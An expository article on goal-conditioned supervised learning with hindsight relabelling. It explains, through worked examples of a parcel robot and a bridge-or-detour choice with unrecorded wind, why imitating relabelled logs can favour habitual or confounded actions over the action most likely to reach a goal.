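# Goal-conditioned supervised learning on confounded logs: why it can fail to recover the intended policy

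## What is goal-conditioned supervised learning, and what is confounding?

Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) trains a machine to bring about requested outcomes. The designer takes recordings of past behaviour, notes which outcome each recording reached, and trains a model to predict the recorded action from the situation and that outcome. When a user names a desired outcome, the machine takes the action the model predicts for it. The method comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, but it replaces most reinforcement learning techniques with prediction.

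However, a model can predict which actions accompanied an outcome in the recordings without identifying an action that will cause that outcome, which is what the user wants. Whoever made the recordings acted for reasons. A reason that also affected the outcome, such as a gust of wind or a patient's frailty, leaves the action and the outcome associated even where the action had no effect. Statisticians call this *confounding*.

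### States, actions and goals

At each moment, an agent (a robot, a program or a person) is in some *state* s and takes an *action* a, and the world then moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that policy π picks action a in state s. A *trajectory* is one run from start to finish, and a *logged trajectory* is a stored run from some earlier agent. The rule that agent followed is the *behaviour policy*, written β(a | s) when it depends only on the recorded state. Often the rule also depends on information missing from the log. For example, a driver reacts to a pedestrian's glance, but the car's log may contain only speeds and positions.

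A *goal* g is an outcome that somebody wants. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) treat it as a yes-or-no test on states. In one of their robot tasks, a puck must come to rest within a fixed distance of a target, wherever the arm ends up. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) use a game whose world is new in every episode, so exact states never recur, and define 512 goals such as holding five pieces of wood. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) let the user choose at run time which state variables count towards success. In each case, a *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), takes both the state s and the goal g as inputs, so one trained model can pursue many goals.

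### Hindsight relabelling

Suppose a delivery robot in the lobby is told to go to the office. It turns left into a corridor, goes straight into the kitchen, then turns right into a storeroom, where the run ends. The *commanded goal* was the office, and the *achieved goal* was the storeroom. Because the robot didn't reach the commanded goal, an algorithm that learns only from successful runs would learn nothing from this one.

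*Hindsight relabelling* replaces the commanded goal with an outcome that the trajectory did reach. The states along the way count as well as the last one, so three moves yield six training examples:

| State | Recorded action | Relabelled goal | Steps to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | Left | Corridor | 1 |
| Lobby | Left | Kitchen | 2 |
| Lobby | Left | Storeroom | 3 |
| Corridor | Straight | Kitchen | 1 |
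| Corridor | Straight | Storeroom | 2 |
| Kitchen | Right | Storeroom | 1 |

The idea of learning about one goal while pursuing another goes back at least to Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993). Andrychowicz et al. popularised it with the example of a hockey player who shoots wide to the right of the net. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. They tested the idea on a task in which the agent must make a string of n bits match a target by flipping one bit at a time, with no signal of progress until the whole string matches. A standard learning algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

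Andrychowicz and colleagues justify swapping the goal afterwards by pointing out that the commanded goal influences what the agent does but not how the world responds. A left turn from the lobby leads into the corridor whether the robot was heading for the office or the storeroom, so the swap does not falsify the record of what the turn did. This argument is sound for the commanded goal, but it does not extend to other things the logging agent may have been reacting to, some of which may strongly influence how the world responds.

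### From relabelling to imitation

Hindsight Experience Replay still needs a reward, a number that scores each step. After swapping the goal, it recomputes the reward and passes it to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. GCSL skips both steps and imitates the relabelled trajectories directly. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) named the method in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. They treat each relabelled example as a demonstration by an expert who had been aiming for the place where the robot ended up.

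With D for the set of relabelled examples, the training objective is a single line:

maximise, over policies π, the average of log π(a | s, g) over the examples (s, a, g) in D.

For each example, the model receives the state and the relabelled goal and assigns a probability to every available action. Its score is the natural log of the probability it gave the recorded action. If the recorded action in the lobby is "left" and the goal is the storeroom, a model that gave "left" a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1, and one that gave it 0.1 scores about −2.3. Training raises the average score by shifting probability towards the recorded actions. With enough data, the model learns to reproduce how often each action appears in the log for a given state and goal.

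Ghosh and his co-authors apply this objective in a loop:

1. Start with an untrained policy and an empty dataset. (In their experiments the first 10,000 steps use random actions.)
2. Draw a goal from the range of goals that matter to the designer, command the current policy to pursue it, and record the trajectory.
3. Relabel the trajectory, pairing each state and action with each state that came later, and add the results to the dataset.
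4. Refit the policy to the whole dataset with the objective above.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new policy.

A trajectory with T states yields T(T − 1)/2 examples, so one run of 50 states gives 1,225. In practice, the program stores whole trajectories and relabels them during training. It picks a trajectory at random, then a moment in it, then a later moment whose state serves as the goal. In the paper's definition of the algorithm, the policy also receives the number of steps remaining, although the experiments went well without that input.

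The dataset keeps every run, because a run that reached the storeroom last week is still an example of how to get there, however bad the policy that produced it. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' measure of success, which is the probability of being at the goal when the episode ends, with no credit for speed. By that measure, they call a relabelled trajectory optimal for the goal it reached. "Optimal" is a strong word, because the robot's one arrival at the storeroom does not establish that turning left was the best way there, or that it would work again.

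GCSL also does not use the fact that the robot missed the office. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, keep the commanded goal in the record so that their variant can learn from such failures. It trains on each trajectory as a success for the relabelled goal and, if the run ended far from the commanded goal, also as evidence against the actions taken.

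There is a second route to the same objective, and it shows more clearly what the training matches to what. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, compare two ways of generating a state, an action and a goal. In the log, an actor whose policy the learner cannot see chooses an action in a state, and the "goal" is whatever future state comes of it:

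p(s, a) · p(future state = g | s, a).

In use, the goal comes first and the policy responds to it:

p(g) · p(s) · π(a | s, g).

They then ask which π makes the second distribution as close as possible to the first, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average, over the log, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first expression to the second. Only one factor in that ratio contains π, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of log π(a | s, g), which is the GCSL objective again. The derivation is correct, but it's easy to miss that the order of action and outcome is reversed when the policy is used. In the log, the action comes before the outcome, whereas the policy receives the outcome as a request before it chooses an action.

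### Logs that other agents made

The loop gives GCSL a chance to correct its errors, since each new policy is run in the environment. A purely offline version has no such loop. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) uses recordings of people steering a simulated robot arm around a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and some buttons. They were asked to do whatever they were curious about, and the recordings carry no task labels. Training samples a random window from the recordings, treats its final observation as the goal, and fits a policy to the actions that led up to it, using the same objective as above.

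Lynch and colleagues describe an operator who looks at the desk, imagines a state to bring about (the ball in the cup), picks one of several ways to do it (place it, toss it, bounce it in), and acts. The log contains camera images, the position of the arm and the actions, but not what the operator had in mind. In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, Ding, Florensa and colleagues (2019) relabelled expert demonstrations with later states from the same demonstration, also using data that the learner had not produced.

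Ghosh and his co-authors say that their procedure closely resembles both of these, except that their agent collects its own data from scratch. This matters because their algorithm learned much more slowly when they froze the policy that collected the data. The method can still start from old logs of any origin, which they count as an advantage.

GCSL also needs no reward function, which is laborious to write by hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a project that needed a cost function with five fairly complicated terms, carefully weighted, to teach a robot to stack one brick on another. GCSL doesn't need a value function either, the running estimate of future reward that makes many reinforcement learning algorithms unstable. Ghosh and colleagues compared GCSL, which maintains one network, with an algorithm that maintains four (a policy, a value function and a slowly updated copy of each).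 GCSL trains its network by ordinary supervised learning, the way one would train an image classifier.

The policy's input can be something other than a goal state. In the *return-conditioned* variant, the policy receives the trajectory's total reward, called its return, and predicts the action taken. Schmidhuber (2019) proposed this mapping from rewards to actions in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, where commands can also specify desired goal states. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that to use such a policy, one sets the reward input to the maximum and takes the action the model predicts. The same survey finds that the approach has had most success with transformers, the network design behind large language models, trained on existing logs. Decision Transformer is the best-known system of this type. The input can also be an instruction in natural language,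 which Zhang and Stadie note can express more abstract goals than a target state can. In all these variants, the model learns to predict an action from a description of what came after it.

### Seeing and doing

The vocabulary for stating what might be wrong with that comes from causal inference. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, introduce it with an example from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory. The season influences how long a farmer runs the lawn sprinkler, and it influences the rain. Sprinkler and rain both make the pavement slippery. A *causal graph* draws each of these variables as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no loops:

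season → sprinkler → slippery pavement
season → rain → slippery pavement

Suppose someone wants to know how slippery the pavement gets when the sprinkler runs for ten minutes. They could look through the records for days when it ran that long. This is *conditioning*, usually written P(slippery | sprinkler = 10). If the farmer waters mostly in summer, those are mostly summer days, so the result mixes the effect of the season with the effect of the sprinkler. Alternatively, they could set the timer to ten minutes every day of the year and look at the pavement. This is an *intervention*, written P(slippery | do(sprinkler = 10)), where do(a) means setting the action to a regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. On the graph, an intervention erases the arrows that point into the variable and leaves the others in place.

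The formulas differ in a single factor. Under conditioning,

P(season, rain, slippery | sprinkler) = P(season | sprinkler) · P(rain | season) · P(slippery | sprinkler, rain),

and under intervention,

P(season, rain, slippery | do(sprinkler)) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(slippery | sprinkler, rain).

Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence about the season, but turning it on is not, because the season then no longer influences whether it is on. A variable can even predict another very well and have no effect on it. In another example from the survey, the gauge on an espresso machine is an excellent guide to the boiler pressure, but forcing the needle to zero does not change the pressure.

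### Confounders, backdoor paths and colliders

A *confounder* is a common cause of the action and the outcome. Kaddour and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients who are nearly well. Even if the treatments are equally effective, patients given the expensive one will have worse recoveries, because severity affects both the choice of treatment and the recovery.

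Such an association arises through a *backdoor path*, a chain of causal links that connects action to outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into the action. The other arrows can point in either direction. For example, rain leads people to carry umbrellas and also causes traffic jams, so the path is umbrella ← rain → traffic jam. Umbrellas and traffic jams therefore tend to occur together, even though leaving umbrellas at home would not reduce traffic. Comparing rainy days only with other rainy days blocks the path.

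A *collider* is a variable on a path with two arrows running into it. It blocks the path when it is not conditioned on, but conditioning on it makes its causes statistically dependent. Within any one season, rain and sprinkler in Pearl's graph are independent, but if the pavement is slippery and no rain has fallen, the sprinkler has probably been on. In GCSL, the achieved goal is a collider because it is an effect of both the action and everything else that influenced the outcome. The training objective conditions on it in every example.

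When the common cause u is on record, the *backdoor adjustment formula* recovers the effect of the action:

P(g | do(a)) = Σ_u P(g | a, u) P(u).

The plain conditional probability, written out in the same way, is

P(g | a) = Σ_u P(g | a, u) P(u | a).

The two sums again differ in only one factor, the weight given to each value of u. The first sum weights each value by how often it occurs across all cases, and the second by how often it occurs among the cases where the agent chose a. For the doctor's records, the adjustment means comparing treatments among patients of equal severity, then averaging the results, weighted by how common each severity is among all patients.

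The formula holds only if the variables in u block every backdoor path between action and outcome, and none of them is an effect of the action. The log must also include u and have enough *coverage*. If the doctor never gave the expensive treatment to mildly ill patients, the analyst has no data to estimate P(g | a, u) for that treatment and group. An effect is *identifiable* if the analyst can compute it from the distribution of the recorded data. If it is not identifiable, collecting more data of the same kind will not help, as it would if the sample were just too small.

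### The log and the intervention

A GCSL policy conditions on the recorded state s, which already adjusts for much of the confounding in the log. If s contains everything that influenced both the logging agent's choice and the outcome, then for a single decision P(g | s, a) equals P(g | s, do(a)) and no further correction is needed. Zhang and Stadie assume that s is sufficient in this way when they write the logging policy as a function of the state alone.

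Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, model an unrecorded variable u that affects both the next state, through a mechanism f_S(s, a, u), and the logging agent's action, through f_A(s, u). Deploying a trained policy π is an intervention, do(π), that replaces f_A and leaves f_S unchanged, so actions no longer vary with u as they did in the log. The log yields estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the frequency of each next state s′ when the logging agent chose a in state s. But the new policy's performance depends on P(s′ | s, do(a)), which averages over u as it occurs in the world. Huang and colleagues name GCSL among the methods that assume no such u exists.

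Control requires interventional probabilities, but the log provides conditional ones. When can a policy learned from conditional probabilities still be used for control?

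## What does the relabelled objective estimate, and what did the designer want?

A short calculation shows exactly what GCSL training estimates. Take the examples that share one state s and one goal g, and let f(a) be the fraction of them in which the agent took action a. The average score on those examples is the sum of f(a) · log π(a | s, g) over all actions. It is highest when π(a | s, g) = f(a), because any other π lowers it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is never negative. Training therefore estimates P(a | s, g), the probability of an action given the outcome that followed. Bayes' rule rewrites this as

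π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

P(g | s, a), the factor a designer would want, is how often the goal followed action a in state s. β(a | s) is how often the logging agent took that action in that state, for whatever reason. The denominator is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to one. An action can therefore get a high probability because the goal often followed it or because the logging agent often took it.

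The meaning of P(g | s, a) depends on how the program picks a later state as the goal. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) analyses a version that favours states soon after the action. It shows that P(g | s, a) is then a *Q-value*, the standard reinforcement learning measure of how good an action is. Here, the Q-value is the expected discounted reward for being at g after taking a in s and then acting as the logging agent did. So the method does contain an estimate of how good each action is, but it multiplies that estimate by another factor, which causes the problem.

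### A robot with one decision

Suppose a robot in a lobby controls only whether each parcel goes on a conveyor belt or in a lift. The belt takes 80% of its parcels to the office and 20% to the storeroom. The lift takes 60% of its parcels to the storeroom and 40% to the kitchen. In 90 of the 100 logged runs, the operator commanded the office, and the robot used the belt 85 times and the lift 5 times. In the other 10, the operator commanded the storeroom, and the robot used the belt and the lift 5 times each.

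If parcels arrive exactly in these proportions, the 90 belt runs put 18 parcels in the storeroom and the 10 lift runs put 6 there. Relabelling turns all 24 runs into examples of how to reach the storeroom, and 18 of them use the belt. The trained policy therefore uses the belt 75% of the time when the goal is the storeroom, although the lift is three times as likely to get the parcel there.

This example has no confounding. The command influences the robot's choice but doesn't affect where the belt or the lift delivers a parcel, so P(g | a) equals P(g | do(a)). A larger log or a bigger network wouldn't help, because 75% is the correct value of the quantity that training estimates.

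### Three policies the designer may have wanted

The designer most likely wanted the policy that takes whichever action gives the best chance of reaching the goal, given what the learner can see. In the storeroom, that policy uses the lift every time.

A designer might instead want to imitate agents who were trying to reach the goal. The target is then P(a | s, commanded goal = g), and estimating it requires a log that records the commands. *GCImOpt* (2026) cites a 2018 system by Codevilla and colleagues that used the expert's intentions as goals in this way. The learned policy is only as good as the agents it imitates. The parcel robot used the belt half the time when told to reach the storeroom, so a policy that imitated it would do the same.

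Or the designer might want the behaviour of a competent expert. An expert often takes the best action, but may also care about things the goal leaves out, such as keeping the lift free for people, and may react to things the learner can't see. *GCImOpt* gets competent behaviour by computing optimal trajectories, and trains goal-conditioned policies on those rather than on recorded behaviour.

| Rule for a storeroom request | Belt | Lift | Parcels that arrive |
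|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best action | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Imitate the runs with a storeroom command | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Sample from the relabelled policy | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| Imitate the whole log | 90% | 10% | 24% |
| Take the relabelled policy's most probable action | 100% | 0% | 20% |

The relabelled policy matches none of the three. It reproduces what the robot did on runs that ended in the storeroom, and on most of those runs the robot was trying to reach the office.

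The bottom row matters in practice because Ghosh and colleagues, after their initial random steps, collect data by taking the most probable action. Here, doing so makes the robot follow the habit more consistently, and it does worse than it would by imitating the whole log.

### From the formula to the best action

Three substitutions separate the Bayes formula from the action with the best chance of success.

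| What the formula uses | What choosing the best action requires |
|---|---|
| Sampling, weighted by how often the logging agent took each action | Picking the action with the highest success rate |
| Success rates when the logging agent makes the later decisions | Success rates when the trained policy makes the later decisions |
| Success rates among cases where the agent chose the action | Success rates when somebody sets the action from outside |

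In the parcel robot example, the only problem is the weighting by habit, because the robot makes no later decisions and nothing influences both its choice and the delivery. This weighting can lead to the wrong action even when every success rate is right. In a task with several steps, the success rates are also wrong because the two agents make different later decisions. They are also wrong when the log omits a common cause of the action and the outcome, because the success rate when an agent chooses an action then differs from the rate when the action is set for it.

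### Does imitating successes improve a policy?

By one measure, the relabelled policy improves on the log. Sampling from it gets 30% of parcels to the storeroom, against 24% for the log as a whole. If Q is the success rate of an action, the new policy's success rate is the average of Q² over the logged actions, divided by the average of Q. This exceeds the log's success rate, which is the average of Q, by the variance of Q divided by its mean, here 0.0144 / 0.24 = 0.06. The gain can never be negative. Eysenbach and colleagues prove the general version, for tasks with many steps, as their Proposition 3.2.

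Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that imitating successes maximises the improvement in the policy subject to a limit on its distance from the old one. The distance is the χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in the actions' probabilities, and the data determine the limit. At every state, the relative improvement equals the size of the policy change, and both equal what Russo calls action-influence, a measure of how much the chance of success varies with the action.

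The parcel example confirms this. Success rises by a quarter, from 24% to 30%. The belt's probability falls by a sixth and the lift's rises by 150%, so the average squared relative change is 0.9 × 0.028 + 0.1 × 2.25, or a quarter. The variance of Q divided by its squared mean is also a quarter.

Russo concludes that exact success conditioning cannot degrade performance, and that its failures are visible because the policy hardly changes. He also considers the common practice in return-conditioned methods of counting a run as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. This can amplify the improvement, but the policy may then become better at exceeding the threshold than at what the designer cares about.

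This is compatible with the title *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* because the two results use different baselines. The 30% is an improvement on the whole log, which is mostly attempts to reach the office. It is a decline from the 40% that the same robot managed when commanded to go to the storeroom. A user who asks for the storeroom will care about the 40%.

### Averaging, then reweighting

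Eysenbach and colleagues call the method outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning and split it into two steps. The averaging step pools the runs from every command, so that the policies for the separate goals merge into one:

β(a | s) = Σ_e β(a | s, e) · p(e | s),

where e is a commanded goal and p(e | s) is how often the agent was pursuing e when it was in state s. The reweighting step multiplies each action's pooled probability by its Q-value for the requested goal. Reweighting always helps or does no harm, as Proposition 3.2 guarantees. Averaging can do more damage than reweighting repairs.

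They establish this with three counterexample results. The learned policy can fall short of the best one (Proposition 3.3). It can do worse at a goal than the policy that collected the data did when pursuing that goal (Proposition 3.4). Repeating the procedure can make the learned policy worse every time (Proposition 3.5). This last result is a problem for GCSL because Ghosh and colleagues present repeated data collection as crucial to its performance.

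The parcel robot reproduces all three. Suppose it repeats the cycle with the same mix of commands, training each time on runs from its latest policy. Office requests now always go by belt, because the lift never reaches the office, and these runs far outnumber the rest. Storeroom deliveries fall from 40% to 30%, then 23%, then 21%, approaching the belt's 20%. Keeping the old runs, as GCSL does, slows the decline but doesn't reverse it. If commands are split evenly between the two goals, the robot ends up using the lift for half of its storeroom requests and improves no further.

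If the operator commands only the storeroom, there is nothing to average. The odds in favour of the lift then triple each round, and the lift's share goes from 50% to 75%, 90% and 96%. Eysenbach and colleagues make the general point that the procedure reaches the optimal policy if there is one desired outcome, it is commanded every time, and the updates are exact. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies how fast such repetition converges.

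In one of their small demonstrations, with one state, a single numerical action and two equally frequent goals, one round of cloning produces policies that earn about 13% less reward than those that collected the data. Another demonstration has three actions and three goals. One goal can be reached only by action 1, and another is reached with probability 0.3 after action 1 and 0.4 after action 3. Repeated cloning finds the best policy for the goal that needs action 1, but for the other two goals it ends with worse policies than it started with.

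These one-state problems are a worst case, as the paper acknowledges, because every goal's policy gets averaged with every other's. So the team also tried a small navigation task with two goals, commanding one nine times as often as the other. The policy became near-optimal for the common goal but stayed poor for the rare one. Sampling error and the limits of a network can't explain this result, because the team computed each update exactly.

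How much this averaging matters elsewhere depends on whether agents with different goals pass through the same states and need to act differently there. Averaging has no effect if their paths never cross, and pooling the data helps if the paths cross but call for similar actions, because each estimate then uses more examples. The danger is greatest with many possible starting points, a wide range of goals, or random dynamics. A delivery robot's lobby is close to the worst case because every trip begins there.

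### Dividing out the habit

Since the unwanted factor is β(a | s), the natural repair is to estimate it and divide by it. This is *normalisation*. Eysenbach and colleagues train a second network to predict the recorded action from the state alone, with no goal. The ratio of the two networks' outputs is proportional to the Q-value:

π(a | s, g) / β(a | s) = P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

For the storeroom, the ratio is 0.75 / 0.9 = 0.83 for the belt and 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 for the lift, which restores the true proportion of one to three. Their *normalised* cloning samples several actions from the policy that collected the data, given the requested command, and picks one with probability proportional to its ratio. The parcel robot began with an even split under a storeroom command, so after one round it chooses the lift 75% of the time and half of the parcels reach the storeroom. With further rounds,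 the share of parcels that reach the storeroom approaches 60%.

Normalisation alone doesn't guarantee convergence, however, because the Q-values still describe what happens when the pooled policy makes the later decisions. The convergence proof therefore needs a filter as well. If a run collected under command e reached another goal e′, the program keeps it as an example for e′ only if the run was almost equally probable under both commands, with a ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Under that rule, with finitely many states, actions and goals and with perfect training, the success measure eventually comes within

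2γε / (1 − γ)²

of the best possible value. Here γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose weight.

At a typical discount factor of 0.99, the lemma's bound is 19,800ε, but the success measure only runs from 0 to 1. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.00005, and a filter that strict would discard nearly every relabelled run. The main experiments used no filter, so the lemma does not cover them. In a separate check on one navigation task, filtering did not hurt performance.

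The evidence for normalisation is therefore mostly empirical, and it is mixed in an informative way. On the robotics and game tasks that Ghosh and colleagues had used to introduce GCSL, the median improvement was 3%, which Eysenbach and colleagues call negligible. They suspected that these benchmarks were accidentally easy, with actions and goals spread almost evenly, so they built skewed versions:

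- For skewed actions, they took a trained GCSL policy and recorded data in which it made its preferred choice only 5% of the time and a random other choice the rest of the time. Normalisation improved the median result by 149%.
- For skewed goals, they narrowed the range of goals or tied their coordinates together, for example by drawing door-opening angles from only half of the original range. They used the narrower range for both training and testing. The median improvement was 62%.

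These numbers show that the mechanism also operates in problems larger than a one-state example. They are a poor guide to what normalisation would gain on a real log, because the action data were deliberately close to a worst case: the agent avoided its own best guess 95% of the time. The gain on a real log depends heavily on who made it and what they were trying to do. A skilled operator tends to choose good actions, so dividing by how often they chose each one discards useful information.

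Another limit is that normalisation corrects only for the habit. The ratio recovers P(g | s, a), which is the right quantity only if it equals P(g | s, do(a)). If an unrecorded cause has distorted the success rates, the distortion remains after normalisation.

A simpler way to change what the policy imitates is to stop counting every run as a success at something. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a line of squares where the agent should learn to go far left or far right. Accepting only the outermost squares as successes discards most runs, so it gave worse policies when data were scarce, but it gave better ones when data were plentiful.

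### What the GCSL lower bound guarantees

GCSL came with a theorem that seems to say this kind of failure shouldn't occur. Ghosh and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C.

J(π) is the probability that policy π reaches the commanded goal, averaged over the goals the designer cares about. J_GCSL(π) is the training score on relabelled data, summed over the steps of a run. T is the number of steps, and C doesn't depend on π. α is the total variation distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of actions, across all states and goals. The proof assumes that a single earlier policy produced all the runs, that relabelling uses only the final state, and that the earlier policy had some chance of reaching its goals.

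With the 50-step runs in their experiments, the penalty is 9,800α², which exceeds 1 once α passes about 0.01. J is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only for very small changes of policy.

Even then, raising a lower bound does not necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. The proof begins with a stricter objective that imitates only the runs that reached their commanded goal. It then adds the runs that missed, relabelled with wherever they ended up. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the extra terms cannot raise the total, and the result is still a lower bound. But they can change which policy scores best. In the parcel log, 4 of the 10 runs with a storeroom command succeeded, 3 by lift and 1 by belt. A policy that imitated only those 4 would choose the lift 75% of the time. Relabelling adds 20 missed runs that ended in the storeroom, 17 by belt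 and 3 by lift, and these reverse the preference.

Ghosh and colleagues find that this gap shrinks as fewer runs miss their goals, or as the missed runs come to resemble the successful ones. This is reassuring when the agent is already competent, but less so when it is trained mainly on its failures, which is the situation relabelling was invented for.

J is also an average over goals, so a designer who watches only that average would miss a decline on one goal that is outweighed by gains on others. After one round of relabelling, the parcel robot's overall success rate rises from 72% to 75% because office requests now always go by belt, but its success rate on storeroom requests falls from 40% to 30%.

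A second theorem in the paper avoids the penalty but requires a deterministic world and a logging policy that might take any action. If the goal is the final outcome and the learned policy is given the number of steps remaining, every action it might take leaves the goal reachable in time. The policy conditions on the goal again at each step, so it reaches the goal even though the logging policy's habits affect its route. The theorem doesn't cover the parcel robot because its belt delivers to the storeroom only by chance.

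### Weighted GCSL

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL*, came at the problem from a different complaint. They trained GCSL on random movements of a point in a plane and found that it took detours, because it gives a roundabout trajectory the same credit as a direct one. Their remedy, weighted GCSL, multiplies each example's score by three weights:

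1. A discount, which counts an example less the longer the agent took to reach the relabelled goal.
2. An exponential of the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would typically do in that state. They cap this weight at 10.
3. A cut-off, which reduces an example to 5% of its weight if its advantage is below a threshold. The threshold rises during training until only the top fifth of examples keep full weight.

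The last two weights require a value function, so the method loses some of the simplicity that made GCSL attractive. They are also meant to offset β(a | s), which stays in the formula. With the parcel robot's success rates as values, the exponential weight would raise the lift's share from 25% to only about 33%. A cut-off between the belt's advantage and the lift's would raise it to about 91%.

On ten simulated tasks, each with one dataset from a noisy expert and one from random actions, weighted GCSL scored higher than plain GCSL in all twenty comparisons. Weighting raised the average return from 30.8 to 44.3 on the random data for the point task, and from 0.6 to 26.7 on the expert data for a robotic hand. Some of this gain comes from the choice of measure, because the return counts time spent at the goal and so rewards early arrival, which plain GCSL is not trained to achieve.

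The plain GCSL in this comparison also estimates something slightly different from the Bayes formula. For continuous actions, Yang and colleagues train the policy by squared error, so it predicts the average recorded action. If half of the successful runs went left around an obstacle and half went right, the average action leads straight into the obstacle. Yang and colleagues introduced the cut-off partly to steer the policy towards one good route instead.

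The paper also proves that the discount gives a tighter lower bound than GCSL's on a stand-in for the discounted return. But the tightness of the bound doesn't explain the results well. Adding a further weight of at least 1, such as a suitably shifted exponential of the advantage, loosens the bound again, yet when the team tested the weights separately, the advantage weight and the cut-off helped more than the discount.

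### Learning from the commanded goal

Weighting does not make up for losing the commanded goal. Zhang and colleagues use that goal as a second training signal in their variant, GCSL with negative feedback. Their model gives each action a separate score between 0 and 1 instead of producing a distribution over actions. The score is meant to be the probability that the action leads to the goal, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. For the commanded goal, the training target is how close the run finished to it. A second network estimates closeness by learning from the recorded runs whether two states lie within a few steps of each other, so nobody has to write a distance function. This is useful when similar observations can come from distant states, as with a laser scanner whose readings can look similar in different rooms.

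With separate scores, an action's best score for a commanded goal is roughly the average closeness achieved by the runs that used it, regardless of how often the agent used it. In the parcel log, that would be 20% for the belt and 60% for the lift. The relabelled half of the training still rewards frequency. Its best score for an action is f / (f + c), where f is the action's share of the relabelled examples and c is a constant that sets how strongly training pushes all scores down. The two halves therefore conflict whenever the agent used less successful actions more often.

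Zhang and colleagues tested this conflict by biasing a navigation agent's policy towards moving right before training, then asking it to reach goals all over the plane. Plain GCSL never recovered from the bias. The agent kept going right, and relabelling kept recording those runs as successes for goals on the right. Weighted GCSL also failed. The version with negative feedback performed nearly as well as an agent without the initial bias.

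They also tested the two kinds of feedback separately and together on a task with an obstacle. Training on relabelled goals alone got stuck, training on commanded goals alone improved slowly, and training on both did best. Contrastive goal-conditioned reinforcement learning also overcame the rightward bias without using the commanded goal. It used states from unrelated runs as negative examples. All of these tests were simulations, with results averaged over five random starts.

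Negative feedback also requires a log that includes the commands, which rules out recordings such as the desk-play data of Lynch and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues point out that a missed goal does not show why the run failed. The cause may be a poor choice of action, an outside disturbance, a faulty motor or an impossible request, but negative feedback penalizes the agent's actions equally in each case.

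## How does an unrecorded common cause change which action looks best?

An outside disturbance causes more trouble when the logging agent anticipated it and the log omits it. This confounding can mislead training even with only one goal, one decision, and no habit of the agent's to correct for.

### A bridge, a detour and the wind

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a river, either by a bridge or by a detour. The wind is calm on half of days and strong on the other half. The robot always gets across the bridge when the wind is calm and never when it is strong. The detour succeeds 80% of the time in either wind condition.

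The operator who steered the robot for the log could feel the wind. They took the bridge with probability 0.9 on calm days and 0.1 on windy ones. If 1,000 runs follow these proportions exactly, they come out like this:

| Wind (not in the log) | Route | Runs | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Bridge | 450 | 450 |
| Calm | Detour | 50 | 40 |
| Strong | Bridge | 50 | 0 |
| Strong | Detour | 450 | 360 |

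Without the first column, the log contains 500 bridge runs with 450 arrivals and 500 detour runs with 400. So P(g | bridge) is 0.9 and P(g | detour) is 0.8, and the bridge looks better. But if the robot took the bridge every day, it would arrive only on the calm half of them. The two calculations for the bridge differ only in the weights on calm and strong wind:

P(g | bridge) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

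P(g | do(bridge)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The operator's choices skew the detour's weights just as badly, since 90% of its runs took place in strong wind. But the skew doesn't change the detour's average success rate, because the rate is 0.8 in both wind conditions.

Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the same pair of sums for expected reward and warn that standard methods give biased estimates when the weights differ. Subtracting one sum from the other gives the size of the error:

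P(g | a) − P(g | do(a)) = Cov(β(a | u), P(g | a, u)) / P(a).

Here u is the hidden condition, β(a | u) is how often the logging agent takes action a under that condition, and the covariance measures how much this frequency and the action's success rate vary together across conditions. For the bridge, the error is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. An action looks better than it is when the agent takes it more often under favourable conditions, and worse when the agent takes it more often under unfavourable ones.

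*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) calls this kind of problem a confounded contextual bandit. A bandit is a decision problem with a single step. The log contains the context, the action and the reward, but the deployed policy must choose an action using only the context.

### What GCSL learns from this log

Of the 850 successful runs, 450 used the bridge, so the trained policy takes the bridge with probability 450/850 ≈ 0.53. It arrives about 64% of the time (0.53 × 50% + 0.47 × 80%). Its greedy version, which always takes the most probable action, always uses the bridge.

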